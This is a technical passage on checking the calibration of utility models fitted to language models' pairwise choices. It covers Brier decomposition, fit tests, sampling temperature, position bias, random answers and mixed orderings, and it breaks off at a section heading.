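A fit can score badly because its probabilities are wrong or because they are uninformative. Gneiting and Raftery call the concentration of the predictions sharpness, and recommend making predictions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Sharpness alone does not make a fit good, because it depends only on the predictions, and an overconfident fit is sharper than the language model's choices justify.

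In 1973 Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, published a decomposition of the Brier score that separates these problems. It groups the answers by their prediction. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, writes it as

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared distance between each group's prediction and its observed frequency. Lower values are better, despite the name, and a fit that is calibrated in the weak sense has a reliability of zero. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. It is high if the fit separates pairs with different choice frequencies. Uncertainty is m(1 − m), where m is the overall frequency.

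For pairs of options, m depends on how the researcher orders them. If each pair counts once in each direction, m is one half and uncertainty is always 0.25. In the worked example, reliability is then 0.0045 and resolution is 0.0504, which gives 0.0045 − 0.0504 + 0.25 = 0.204. If the option with the higher predicted probability always comes first instead, m is 0.688, uncertainty falls to 0.215 and resolution falls to 0.015. The total is the same, but the reference forecast, a 68.8% chance for that option, already uses the fit's ranking, so resolution measures only how well the fit distinguishes strong preferences from weak ones. If pairs count in both directions, resolution also measures how well the fit ranks the options, and uncertainty is the same in every study.

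The average squared distance of the predictions from one half is a simple measure of sharpness. In this example it is 0.083, well above the resolution of 0.050, because the predictions vary more than the frequencies do. Sharpness and resolution would be equal if the fit were calibrated. A fit that predicts one half for every pair has zero reliability error, zero sharpness and zero resolution.

In their guidance on checking forecasts, Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. For example, dividing every utility gap by 1.5 changes the predictions but not which pairs share a prediction. Improving resolution requires a utility model that gives different predictions to pairs with different choice frequencies, for instance by estimating the utilities more precisely or by giving options their own variances.

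Siegert shows that reliability is also the score of the original fit minus that of the recalibrated fit, and that resolution is the score of the reference forecast minus that of the recalibrated fit. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every proper score has a similar decomposition. For log-loss in the example, reliability is 0.018, resolution is 0.110 and uncertainty is 0.693.

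The score differences also avoid a problem with bins. If predictions vary within a bin and the formula uses their average, the three terms generally don't add up to the fit's actual score. Chance variation in the frequencies also inflates both reliability and resolution. With only 20 independent answers per bin, it would add about 0.01 to each, more than twice the real reliability term of 0.0045. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that the decomposition of observed scores therefore overstates what recalibration could achieve. Testing the correction on new pairs avoids this bias.

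### Testing whether the misfit exceeds chance

A fit that scores above its estimated noise floor may still be correct, because both the score and the floor vary by chance. A goodness-of-fit test calculates how often a misfit as large as the observed one would occur if the utility model were true.

The statistician Frederick Mosteller published such a test for the Thurstonian model with equal variances. Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, converts each proportion into an angle, θ = arcsin √f, measured in degrees. The variance of this angle is about 821/n whatever the true probability, so errors on different pairs are comparable. With θ′ for the observed proportion and θ″ for the fitted one, the statistic is

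χ² = n Σ (θ″ − θ′)² / 821

If the model is true, this approximately follows a chi-square distribution. The degrees of freedom are the number of pairs minus the number of free utilities, which is (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 when all pairs of k options are compared.

Mosteller illustrated the test with baseball's 1948 American League, in which each of the eight teams played every other about 22 times. The statistic was 14.78 on 21 degrees of freedom, so chance alone would produce a worse fit more than 80% of the time. Other baseball records also tended to fit too well, and he reported a suggestion that the mixture of home and away games might be the reason. Such a mixture makes a team's overall share of wins less variable. Position bias has the same effect when a language model is asked equally often in both orders, so the test can accept a utility model that it should reject.

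The test is also insensitive to some kinds of misfit. For three closely matched options with 48 observations per pair, an error of 0.125 in one pair's probability raises the chance of rejection only from 5% to 16%. Mosteller expected the test to be good at detecting options that don't fit on a single scale but very poor at detecting departures from the normal curve, so it can't settle the choice between the normal and logistic link functions. It may also miss a single option with an unusual variance if that option is near the middle of the scale.

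The deviance test uses log-loss instead of angles. Its statistic is twice the sum, over all pairs, of n × D(f̂, q), the number of answers times the divergence of the prediction from the observed frequency. The researcher compares it with the same chi-square distribution. This works well if each option in a pair is expected to win at least several times, which is rarely the case for a decisive language model. With 20 answers per pair, a pair with a correct prediction of 0.99 adds 0.70 to the statistic on average, and one with a correct prediction of 0.999 adds only 0.16, whereas the average under the chi-square distribution is 1. If most pairs are this lopsided, the statistic can be well below the cut-off even when the predictions fit poorly.

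A parametric bootstrap replaces the chi-square distribution with a simulation. The program treats the fitted utilities as true, simulates as many answers for each pair as the language model gave, refits the utilities and recalculates the statistic. It repeats this a thousand times, and the p-value is the share of simulated statistics at least as large as the real one. The simulation should repeat every step of the original procedure, including any penalty and any adaptive choice of pairs. If the test uses held-out pairs, the program should fit the utilities to simulated answers for the fitting pairs and test them on simulated answers for the held-out pairs. Otherwise the p-value doesn't account for error in the estimated utilities, and the test rejects correct models too often.

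*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) develops a test for any utility model in which a fixed link function converts utility differences into probabilities. This covers the logistic model and the Thurstonian model with equal variances. The test fits the utilities to half of the answers about each pair. On the other half, it computes for each pair the same noise-corrected estimate of (q − p)² that measures strong calibration. This estimate has no noise floor, so its sum over pairs directly estimates the total squared misfit. Makur and Singh set the cut-off by simulating data from many sets of random utilities and taking the 95th percentile of the resulting statistics, whereas a parametric bootstrap would simulate from the fitted utilities.

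Makur and Singh prove that if all pairs are compared, the smallest misfit the test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), where n is now the number of options and k is the number of answers per pair. Collecting four times as many answers per pair therefore halves the smallest detectable misfit, and no other test can improve on this rate. The proof assumes that all choice probabilities are at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1, which may not hold for a language model that almost always picks the same option from a pair.

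They also applied the test to a public leaderboard that compares chatbots in pairs. For small groups of the most frequently compared chatbots, about 10% of the random splits of the data exceeded the cut-off. For the top 21, about 60% did. A single scale thus fitted small groups well but larger groups less well, which is a reason to test a utility model on the full set of options it is meant to cover.

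With enough answers, all these tests will reject any utility model that isn't exactly true. Suppose every prediction in a set of 500 held-out pairs is 0.81 and the true rate is 0.80. With 16 answers per pair, a deviance test at the 5% level rejects the fit only slightly more often than it would a perfect one. With 170 answers per pair, it rejects the fit more than half the time, even though an error of one percentage point would hardly matter for most purposes. A small study could also fail to reject predictions that are off by ten percentage points.

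A p-value should be reported with the typical prediction error (the square root of the average squared misfit) and a confidence interval for that error. Resampling whole pairs gives an approximate interval. If the choice frequencies for some prompts come from token probabilities, those frequencies have no sampling noise, so a test against such noise would reject every imperfect fit. For those prompts, only the size of the error is informative.

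## How temperature changes the frequencies and the fit

Temperature divides a language model's token scores before they become probabilities. At lower temperatures the language model picks its favored option more often, and at higher temperatures it chooses more evenly among the options. A utility model fitted at one temperature can therefore be badly calibrated at another for the same language model.

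### The rule for a single-token answer

Suppose the language model answers one fixed prompt with a single token, "A" or "B", whose scores are z(A) and z(B). At temperature T, each token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T). Dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

log-odds of A over B = ( z(A) − z(B) ) / T = d/T

where d is the log-odds at a temperature of 1. The rest of the vocabulary cancels out, so the rule holds for the frequency of A among replies that give either label.

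If d is 2, the language model picks A 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 88% at 1 and 73% at 2. The table shows the same conversion for other values of d.

| Frequency at T = 1 | Frequency at T = 0.5 | Frequency at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.81 |

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proves that sampling a token this way is equivalent to making a choice under the random-noise account of the logistic model. Each token's score is its fixed utility, and temperature sets only the size of the noise.

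Suppose a researcher fits a utility model at temperature 1, and its predictions match the frequencies perfectly. If she tests it on answers collected at temperature 0.5, every observed log-odds is twice the predicted one, so the calibration slope is 2 and the fit looks underconfident. If she tests it at temperature 2, the slope is 0.5 and the same fit looks overconfident. In general, the slope equals the fitting temperature divided by the test temperature.

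A difference in temperature between the answers used for fitting and those used for testing is easy to mistake for an error in the utilities. The overconfident fit in the worked reliability diagram had a slope of about two thirds. A perfect fit made at a temperature of 1 would show the same slope on answers collected at 1.5. Dividing the utility gaps by 1.5 would correct the predictions in both cases. Held-out accuracy can't reveal either problem because it doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities.

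The rule holds for each prompt's frequency but not for an average over prompts. In the earlier example, the language model picked x with frequency 0.95 under one wording and 0.65 under another, for a pooled frequency of 0.80. At a temperature of 0.5, the two frequencies become 0.997 and 0.78, which average 0.89, but applying the rule to the pooled 0.80 gives 0.94. The rule also fails for frequencies averaged over the two orders of a pair when the language model has a position bias.

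### Carrying a fit over to another temperature

A researcher who knows the temperature used for the fit and the temperature to be predicted can try to correct the predictions without collecting new answers. In a logistic model, the utility gap between two options is the log-odds of choosing one over the other, so dividing every utility from a fit at temperature 1 by T gives the right predictions at temperature T. This holds exactly if the original predictions were right and each pair has one fixed prompt.

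With a normal link function, the correction is only approximate. Close to a probability of one half, halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap between the means. But the equivalent factor is only 1.69 for a pair with a frequency of 0.95 at temperature 1, and 1.60 for a pair at 0.99, so no single constant suits every pair. If the researcher doubles all the gaps, the Thurstonian model predicts that the language model will pick the less favored option of the 0.95 pair about once in 2,000 answers, whereas the temperature rule gives about once in 360.

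If every option has the same variance, a language model whose single-token choices fit the normal curve exactly at one temperature therefore can't fit it exactly at another. The discrepancy is small for close pairs and grows as the preference gets stronger. A safer correction converts each Thurstonian prediction to log-odds, divides by T and converts back. This matches the temperature rule at every probability, but the corrected predictions no longer come from a single set of means and variances.

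### Temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the sampling program always takes the token with the highest score, so every fixed prompt has a choice frequency of 0 or 1, apart from exact ties. A language model that would pick x 51% of the time at temperature 1 picks it every time at temperature 0, as does one that would pick it 99.9% of the time. The answers still show which option is ahead in each pair, but not by how much.

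If a single ranking explains all the answers, a logistic fit has no finite solution without a penalty, for the same reason that an option with only wins has no finite utility. If some answers contradict the ranking, the fit can have finite utility gaps. Its predicted probabilities then describe how often the ranking is right across pairs, so they can be calibrated only in the weak sense. If a fit from temperature 1 is tested at temperature zero, every prediction of 0.8 is off by either 0.2 or 0.8, even if it was exactly right at temperature 1. Accuracy is the only measure from the earlier sections that still makes sense at temperature zero.

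*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting word ratings from language models, warns that commercial services are not fully deterministic even at temperature zero. A few inconsistent answers at this setting therefore don't measure the strength of a preference.

*Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) measures how strongly data fields associated with a social group affect a language model's choices. Using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it compared one answer per prompt at temperature 0 with 20 answers per prompt at temperature 1. In one setting, the estimated effect was 22.2 percentage points from the single answers and 16.3 from the repeated ones. The paper notes that it can't attribute the difference to either temperature or the number of answers, because both changed. Still, temperature 0 can easily distort such estimates because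 the model gives only its more likely choice. A shift in a choice's probability from 0.45 to 0.55 then looks like a complete reversal, while a shift from 0.6 to 0.9 doesn't show up at all.

### Where the rule fails

When a language model reasons before answering, temperature affects every token of its reasoning. Suppose the model can begin its reasoning in three ways. The first has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to y, while the other two have probabilities of 0.3 each and always lead to x. At temperature 1, the model picks x 60% of the time. Halving the temperature squares the three probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, so x falls to 53%. Squaring and rescaling the overall 60% and 40% would instead predict a rise to 69%. At temperature zero, the model always begins in the first way and picks y, so a fit that was accurate at temperature 1 would predict the wrong preference.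 The same reversal can happen without reasoning if several different tokens can represent the same label, such as "A" with and without a leading space.

Many sampling programs also discard unlikely tokens. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes nucleus (top-p) sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, a label with a probability of 0.96 is the only token kept, so the language model never gives the other answer. In a reliability diagram, the observed frequencies would jump to 1 near the top of the range, and dividing the utilities by a constant can't reproduce that jump.

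Truncation removes more answers at lower temperatures if the program applies the temperature first. At a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p threshold of 0.95, the language model always picks any option that it would pick more than 81% of the time at temperature 1. Top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, doesn't change the relative frequencies of the two labels if it keeps both. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) notes that disabling both kinds of truncation preserves the full distribution.

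High temperatures cause a different problem by raising the combined probability of thousands of unlikely tokens. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.80 and "B" 0.19, and 10,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally. At a temperature of 2, only about 12% of replies would begin with either label. The ratio of A to B would still follow the rule, but the researcher would have to discard most replies. Studies that asked for longer replies had related problems. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), which used a language model to simulate shoppers, got erratic and nonsensical responses at temperatures above 1.8, and *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) found most of its language models incoherent at 2.

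Researchers can't always choose the temperature. *Expressing Social Emotions* used the default setting for one reasoning model because no other was available. OpenAI's interface accepts values from 0 to 2 and Anthropic's from 0 to 1, although individual models may have narrower limits.

Some services calculate the token probabilities they report before dividing the scores by the temperature. The guide to word ratings lists temperature zero with log probabilities as one way to collect data, which is informative only if the probabilities come from before the division. Otherwise the top token would always have a probability of 1. Providers can change when they calculate the probabilities, so researchers should check the current documentation. They can also request the probabilities for the same prompt at temperatures of 1 and 0.5. If the log-odds don't double at 0.5, the service is probably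 reporting probabilities from before the division, and the researcher has to divide the log-odds by T to match answers sampled at temperature T. At a temperature of 1, the division has no effect. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, the average token probability of choosing a brand of diapers nearly equalled its share of the sampled choices over 1,000 runs at that temperature.

### Stable rankings at different temperatures

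Mazeika and colleagues collected most of their data at a temperature of 1. In an appendix, they fitted Thurstonian models at several temperatures for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, then correlated the mean utilities and found that every correlation was above 0.99. For GPT-4o, the number of answers per prompt affected the means more than the temperature did.

This correlation supports the claim that the ranking of the outcomes and their relative spacing are stable. Like the paper's other robustness checks, it ignores scale and covers only the means, so it doesn't measure calibration. If halving the temperature exactly doubled every utility, the correlation would be 1, but the first fit would still have a slope of 2 on the new answers.

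Even a correlation of 0.99 permits some differences in spacing. In the earlier example, where the means follow a normal distribution and the average confidence is 90%, the gap between two options can still shift by about 0.43 standard deviations of the difference in a typical case after the scales are matched. That would move a prediction from 0.50 to 0.67.

Other studies find similar stability in rankings. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B to choose between countries on six traits, covering all 105 pairs of 15 countries at six temperatures from 0 to 1. The average rank correlation with the results at temperature 1 was at least 0.976, and countries moved by about half a place or less on average. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, compared temperature zero with the temperatures that vendors recommend and found no significant difference for any of 11 language models.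 For single-token answers, stable rankings are expected because dividing every log-odds by T doesn't change their order. These results are therefore compatible with large changes in the choice frequencies.

### Measurements of how sharply choices respond

A more direct test uses a sensitivity parameter, which multiplies the utilities in a logistic model. A higher value means that the same utility gap produces more lopsided choices. If sampling noise is the only source of variation, the parameter should be proportional to 1/T, where T is the sampling temperature.

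*Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) fitted such a sensitivity parameter to a language model's answers to decision problems under uncertainty. It was close to infinite at temperature 0, 13.25 at 0.5 and 8.93 at 1. Sensitivity fell as temperature rose, as expected, but halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised it by a factor of only about 1.5 instead of 2.

Temperature made hardly any difference in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), which measured how the chance that a language model adopts an opinion depends on how many others hold it. The study fitted an S-shaped curve, equivalent to the logistic one, for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Under the rule, the curve should be five times as steep at 0.1 as at 0.5, but the three curves nearly coincided. One possible explanation is that most of the variation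 came from differences between prompts. If each prompt already produces an almost certain answer, lowering the temperature changes little.

Variation between questions also complicates fits made at temperature zero. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests language models as booking agents, refitted its choice model at a temperature of 0.7 for two language models that respond to the content of the offers. The signs of their coefficients stayed the same, but the price coefficient of Gemma3 4B was larger at 0.7 than at zero, whereas added sampling noise would shrink it. The 1/T rule doesn't apply to a finite coefficient fitted at temperature zero, because that coefficient reflects how well the fitted features explain fixed answers to different questions. PriceBench also used a top-p threshold of 0.95, which at temperature 0.7 could remove options with probabilities of up to 11% at temperature 1.

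### Helzner's pilot studies

The most detailed measurements come from Jeff Helzner's *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed* (2026) and the technical reports behind it. Helzner estimates a parameter, α, that describes how strongly choices follow differences in subjective expected utility, which is the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the chooser thinks each one is.

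In the first pilot, GPT-4o decided which of several insurance claims to forward for investigation. It first wrote a short assessment of each claim, then saw the assessments together and chose one claim. It saw each of 100 problems, drawn from 30 claims, three times with the claims in different positions, and so made 300 choices at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1.5. Helzner fitted α separately at each temperature, then fitted a straight line to the five values. α fell by about 25 per unit of temperature, with a probability of 0.99 that the true slope was negative. The slope appears as −31 in some of the reports because their code divides the covariance by n − 1 but the variance by n, which inflates the slope by a quarter when there are five temperatures.

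A second GPT-4o study, *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026), replaced the claims with gambles on drawing colored balls from urns, some with unknown contents. In this study, α fell by about 38 per unit of temperature. The table compares the study's median estimates of α with values calculated by applying the 1/T rule to the estimate at temperature 1.

| Temperature | Estimated α | 1/T rule |
|---|---|---|
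| 0 | 110 | infinite |
| 0.3 | 107 | 280 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 120 |
| 1.0 | 84 | 84 |
| 1.5 | 52 | 56 |

The estimates of α are close to the rule at temperatures between 1 and 1.5 but level off at lower temperatures. Choices that the fitted utilities can't explain limit α even when sampling noise disappears. The prior on α, which put most of its probability between 10 and 124, also holds down very large estimates. Temperature affected the written assessments as well as the final choice, and the first GPT-4o report says that the design can't separate these effects.

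Helzner then gave the insurance task to a Claude model from Anthropic, at temperatures from 0 to 1. The Claude report gives median estimates of 71, 53, 73, 71 and 56, with no clear trend. The slope was about −3, with a probability of 0.56 that it was negative. The report identifies the model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its printed configuration lists Claude Sonnet 4.

Helzner concludes that the same temperature setting can't be assumed to have the same effect at two providers. The warning is sensible, but the evidence that these language models differ is weak. With the slope error corrected, the 90% interval for Claude's slope runs from about −43 to 31, which includes GPT-4o's slope of −25. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a later paper on these studies, calculates that the Claude design could reliably detect only slopes of about 36 or more in either direction.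 It would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's.

The different temperature ranges matter too. Helzner's *2×2 Factorial Synthesis* (2026), which combines all four pairings of language model and task, repeats the GPT-4o analysis without the answers sampled at temperature 1.5. The probability of a negative slope drops from 0.98 to 0.77 on the gambles, the same as for Claude on that task. It drops only to 0.94 on the insurance claims. The pilots give good evidence that α falls with temperature in GPT-4o over the full range, but they don't settle whether it also falls in Claude.

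### What to report and which temperature to test

Researchers who publish a fit should report the temperature used to sample the answers behind it. *How AI Systems Think About Education* reports that it kept the default of 1.0 to capture the language model's typical behavior. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also says that its fitted sensitivities mix the language model's preferences with the provider's sampling method, so readers should take them as values at a nominal temperature of 1. Researchers should also report any top-p or top-k limit, whether the language model reasoned first, the exact model version, and whether token probabilities come from before or after the temperature adjustment. If the fitting and test answers used different settings, researchers should report both sets of settings.

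A test of whether a utility model describes the data it was fitted to should use the same settings as the fit. A temperature of 1 without truncation is the best default, because the frequencies then follow the language model's unaltered probabilities. To predict choices in actual use, researchers should test with the temperature and reasoning settings that users will have. Correcting a fit by the 1/T rule is reasonable for single-token answers, but researchers should check the corrected fit on held-out pairs sampled at the new temperature.

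Asking some held-out pairs at two temperatures also helps explain a misfit. If the log-odds for each prompt double when the temperature is halved, the variation comes from sampling the answer token. If they barely change, the variation comes from another source, such as the reasoning trace, or the service may be ignoring the temperature setting.

A higher temperature can make large utility gaps easier to measure. With log-odds of 6, the language model picks the less favored option about once in 400 answers at a temperature of 1 and once in 56 at 1.5. After converting back with the rule, one answer at 1.5 gives about as much information about the gap as three answers at 1. This works only for single-token answers sampled without truncation, and only while most replies still begin with one of the two labels.

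## Misfits of shape: position bias, random choices and several orderings

If a fit's only error is its scale, dividing every utility gap by one constant corrects it. Rescaling can't correct the misfit that results if a language model favors whichever option comes first, answers some questions at random, or ranks the options differently from one answer to the next. Position bias and random answers bend the points on a reliability diagram into a curve. Changes in ranking scatter the points, so that pairs with the same predicted probability have different choice frequencies.

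### Position bias

Let d be the utility gap between x and y in the logistic model, and suppose the language model adds b to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. It then picks x with log-odds d + b when x comes first and d − b when x comes second. Order averaging, which asks each pair in both orders and takes the mean of the two frequencies, gives

f = ½ [ logistic(d + b) + logistic(d − b) ]

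where logistic(t) stands for 1 / (1 + e^−t). A bias of 4 means that the language model picks the first of two equally good options 98% of the time.

| Utility gap | No position bias | Bias of 4 | Bias of 4, temperature halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.99 | 0.9998 |

With this bias, the order-averaged frequency stays near one half when the gap is small, then rises steeply as the gap passes 4. The curve is about seven times as steep at a gap of 4 as at 0, whereas the logistic and normal curves are both steepest at 0.

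Rescaling a logistic fit cannot make it match this shape. Suppose the true gaps are spread evenly from 1 to 10 and the fit recovers them up to a common factor. Cross-entropy is lowest when that factor is about 0.39. The fit then predicts 0.76 for a gap of 3, where the frequency is 0.63, and 0.96 for a gap of 8, where the frequency is 0.99. On the diagram, the points lie below the diagonal in the middle of the range and above it near the top. The calibration slope is still 1 because the two errors offset each other.

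Temperature also changes the shape of the curve, because it divides the bias as well as the gap. Halving the temperature lowers the frequency at a gap of 2 from 0.56 to 0.51, leaves the one at 4 at 0.75, and raises the one at 6 from 0.94 to 0.99. Doubling only the utilities would move every frequency in the table away from one half. At a temperature of zero, every gap smaller than the bias gives exactly one half and every larger gap gives 1. Raising the temperature can make a weak preference easier to detect. At a temperature of 4, the frequency for a gap of 1 would be 0.55 instead of 0.52.

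Small biases cause much less misfit. The plateau near one half appears only if b is above about 1.32, the value at which the model picks the favored position 79% of the time when the options are equally good. With a bias of 1, the order-averaged log-odds are 0.80 for a gap of 1 and 2.61 for a gap of 3, so shrinking all the gaps by 10 to 20% comes close to the correct log-odds.

A researcher who has token probabilities for both orders can remove the bias by averaging the log-odds instead of the frequencies. If L₁ is the log-odds of x when it comes first and L₂ when it comes second, then

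d = ½ (L₁ + L₂)  and  b = ½ (L₁ − L₂)

If the frequencies of 0.95 and 0.65 in the earlier pooling example came from the two orders, the gap would be 1.78 instead of the 1.39 implied by their average, and the bias would be 1.16. A unanimous sample has infinite log-odds, so it is better to keep the two orders separate and estimate b along with the utilities. The fitted model can then predict the frequency in each order, or average its two predictions to match the order-averaged frequency. A single value of b is enough only if the bias is about the same for every pair, which the researcher can check by comparing L₁ − L₂ across pairs.

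### Position bias read as indifference

Mazeika and colleagues report in Appendix G of their paper that GPT-4o, when choosing between $3,000 and a car, answered "A" whichever option came first. It picked the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. They also found that, on five pairs where neither model had a clear favorite, GPT-4o tended towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly towards "B".

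They conclude that language models have learned to always pick the same letter as a way of expressing indifference when they have to choose. If so, averaging over both orders is the right treatment, because a model that answers "A" in both orders then gets a frequency of one half for each option. As evidence, they report that order averaging markedly raised held-out accuracy across a wide range of language models. They also found that order effects were rarer in larger models.

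The appendix responds to critics who had pointed out online that the order of the options sometimes affected the answer more than their content did. The critics accepted that averaging controls for this, but argued that the preferences must still be weak or overwhelmed by simple heuristics, so the questions may not measure what the paper says they measure. The paper's first author answered that indifferent people might also always pick "A", and that a utility model correctly records such answers as indifference. One of the critics found this persuasive.

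The gain in accuracy from averaging doesn't show whether the language model is indifferent or has a weak preference that the bias overrides. Without averaging, a pair on which the model always answers "A" counts as a preference for whichever option the researcher happened to list first, and no set of utilities can predict that. Averaging removes these arbitrary labels, so it raises accuracy in either case.

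These two cases are hard to distinguish from sampled answers. With a bias of 4 and a gap of 1, the language model picks x 99% of the time when x comes first and 5% of the time when it comes second. If a researcher sampled ten answers in each order, all twenty would be "A" more than half the time, even though a language model with the same gap and no bias would pick x in 73% of answers. The probabilities of the answer labels are more informative, and a researcher could use them to compute ½(L₁ + L₂) while raising the sum of money in steps from $1,000 to $10,000. If this estimate of the gap rises steadily, GPT-4o has a graded preference that the bias hides. If it stays at zero over a wide range of sums, the indifference reading is right.

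Averaging frequencies across orderings could hide a large position effect, as one critic's example shows. He asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between saving a person from a terminal illness and receiving $30. He found a 68% chance that it would take the money when the life was listed first, but a 99.999% chance that it would choose the life when the life was listed second. The order-averaged frequency for the life is 0.66, which gives a logistic gap of about 0.7, while the average of the two log-odds is 5.4. These figures are unreliable, since the paper's first author got over 95% for the life with the same prompt and the critic's results changed between runs.

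Larger variances in a Thurstonian model can't reproduce the effect of a strong position bias, although another participant defended the paper by treating position as one more source of the variance that the model already includes. Extra normal variance flattens the link function but leaves it steepest at a gap of zero. With a strong position bias, the order-averaged curve is steepest where the gap is about equal to the bias and much flatter at zero.

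Even if the indifference interpretation is right, a fit to order-averaged frequencies describes only the average of the two orders. For the $3,000 and the car, a prediction of one half matches that average but is off by 0.5 for any prompt a user could send.

### Answers chosen at random

Suppose that a share α of the answers are coin flips and the rest follow the logistic model. The choice frequency is then

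f = α/2 + (1 − α) logistic(d)

f can't exceed 1 − α/2, however large the gap, because the less favored option wins half of the coin flips. If α is 0.2, the ceiling is 0.90. A gap of 1 then gives a frequency of 0.68 instead of 0.73, a gap of 3 gives 0.86 instead of 0.95, and a gap of 6 gives 0.898 instead of 0.998.

Chawla and colleagues include this formula in their utility model because language models often decline to choose between two alternatives, especially in difficult ethical cases, and may state that they are picking at random. Misreading the answers has the same effect. If the counting program swaps the two options in 5% of replies, the frequencies are the same as if the language model had flipped a coin in 10% of them.

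On the diagram, the observed frequencies level off below 1 while the predictions keep rising toward 1, so the fit is overconfident for the most lopsided pairs. Suppose three options have true gaps of 3 between x and y and between y and z, and the share of coin flips, α, is 0.2. Both neighboring pairs then have a frequency of 0.86, and an ordinary logistic fit gives each a gap of 1.83. Adding the two gaps gives 3.67 and a prediction of 0.975 for x over z, but the language model picks x only 90% of the time. Dividing all the gaps by a constant large enough to correct this prediction would make the other two too low. Lowering the temperature doesn't raise the maximum frequency unless it also reduces the share of coin flips.

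Researchers can estimate α directly from questions with an obvious answer. A language model that understands the question should always prefer $10,000 to $10. If a researcher asks 100 such questions 20 times each and the model picks the smaller sum in 5% of the 2,000 answers, α is about 0.1. The wrong answers should be spread thinly over the questions. If they all come from a few questions, the model is misunderstanding those questions rather than choosing at random.

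The formula assumes that random choices are equally common on every pair. If the language model chooses at random only when a choice is hard, the curve has no ceiling but is too flat near one half, much like the plateau from position bias. Plotting the two orders separately distinguishes the causes, because random choices give frequencies near one half in both orders, while position bias gives a high frequency in one order and a low one in the other.

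### Estimating the link function

If b and α are the same for every pair, the choice frequency still rises with the utility gap. Position bias and random choices then change only the link function, so estimating that function from the data can account for both.

*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) describes such a fit. The method first estimates the utilities using the logistic curve. It then holds them fixed and uses isotonic regression to fit a new curve from the utility gaps to the observed frequencies. It re-estimates the utilities with the new curve and keeps alternating between the two steps. No step increases the error on the fitting data. Apart from monotonicity, the only condition on the curve is that the probabilities of x over y and y over x add up to one.

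Applying isotonic regression to the predictions after an ordinary fit changes the curve once but leaves the utilities unchanged, even though a wrong link function distorts them too. In the coin-flip example, the logistic curve converts the observed frequencies into gaps of 1.83 between x and y, 1.83 between y and z, and 2.18 between x and z. The first two should sum to the third but don't, so no set of utilities can match all three. With the right curve, the gaps are 3, 3 and 6, which add up.

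Yamasaki tested the method on artificial data and on results from football, baseball and tennis, and found that it could improve the predicted probabilities and the ranking. It has not been tested on language models. If the curve is not logistic, re-estimating the utilities can have several solutions, and the program may return a poor one. The estimated curve can also reach exactly 0, so squared error is a safer score than log-loss.

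A flat stretch at one half means that the fit predicts a tie between options with different utilities. Yamasaki regards this as a benefit, since the fit can leave two options tied when the data don't show which has the higher utility. With strong position bias, though, many pairs would fall on such a stretch, and the data would contain little information about the spacing of their utilities. If data for the two presentation orders are available separately, estimating b directly uses more of the information in them. Including b and α also adds only two parameters to the logistic formula, which is preferable when data are scarce.

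### Several orderings of the options

A language model's answers may combine several rankings. Reasoning traces that stress fairness might favor x, for instance, and traces that stress cost might favor y. If ordering k supplies a share π_k of the answers and puts the gap at d_k, the frequency is

f = Σ π_k logistic(d_k)

Suppose two orderings are equally common and give gaps of +3 and −1. The frequency is (0.95 + 0.27)/2, or 0.61. The average gap is 1, and a single logistic model predicts 0.73 for that gap.

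Other pairs can have the same average gap but different frequencies. The frequency is 0.73 if both orderings give a gap of 1, and 0.51 if they give gaps of +6 and −4. A fit that recovers the average gaps predicts 0.73 for all three pairs, so their points line up vertically on a plot of individual pairs. As with the two clusters in the earlier example, recalibration cannot separate them, and neither can an estimated link function.

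With three orderings, the language model can even usually choose x over y, y over z and z over x. If a third of the answers follow the ranking x, y, z, another third y, z, x, and the rest z, x, y, each of those three choices has a frequency of two thirds. All three options win equally often, so a logistic fit gives them equal utilities and predicts one half for each pair. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785.

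Strong stochastic transitivity is a condition that detects some of these cases without fitting any utilities. It requires that whenever f(x, y) and f(y, z) are both at least one half,

f(x, z) ≥ max( f(x, y), f(y, z) )

If a single link function converts all the gaps into frequencies, the condition must hold, because the gap between x and z is the sum of the other two and so is at least as large as either. A mixture of orderings can break the condition. Suppose two equally common orderings both put x ahead of y by 1, but one puts y ahead of z by 5 and the other puts y behind z by 4. The frequencies are then 0.73 for x over y, 0.51 for y over z and 0.52 for x over z, but the condition requires the last to be at least 0.73.

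### Evidence from seven language models

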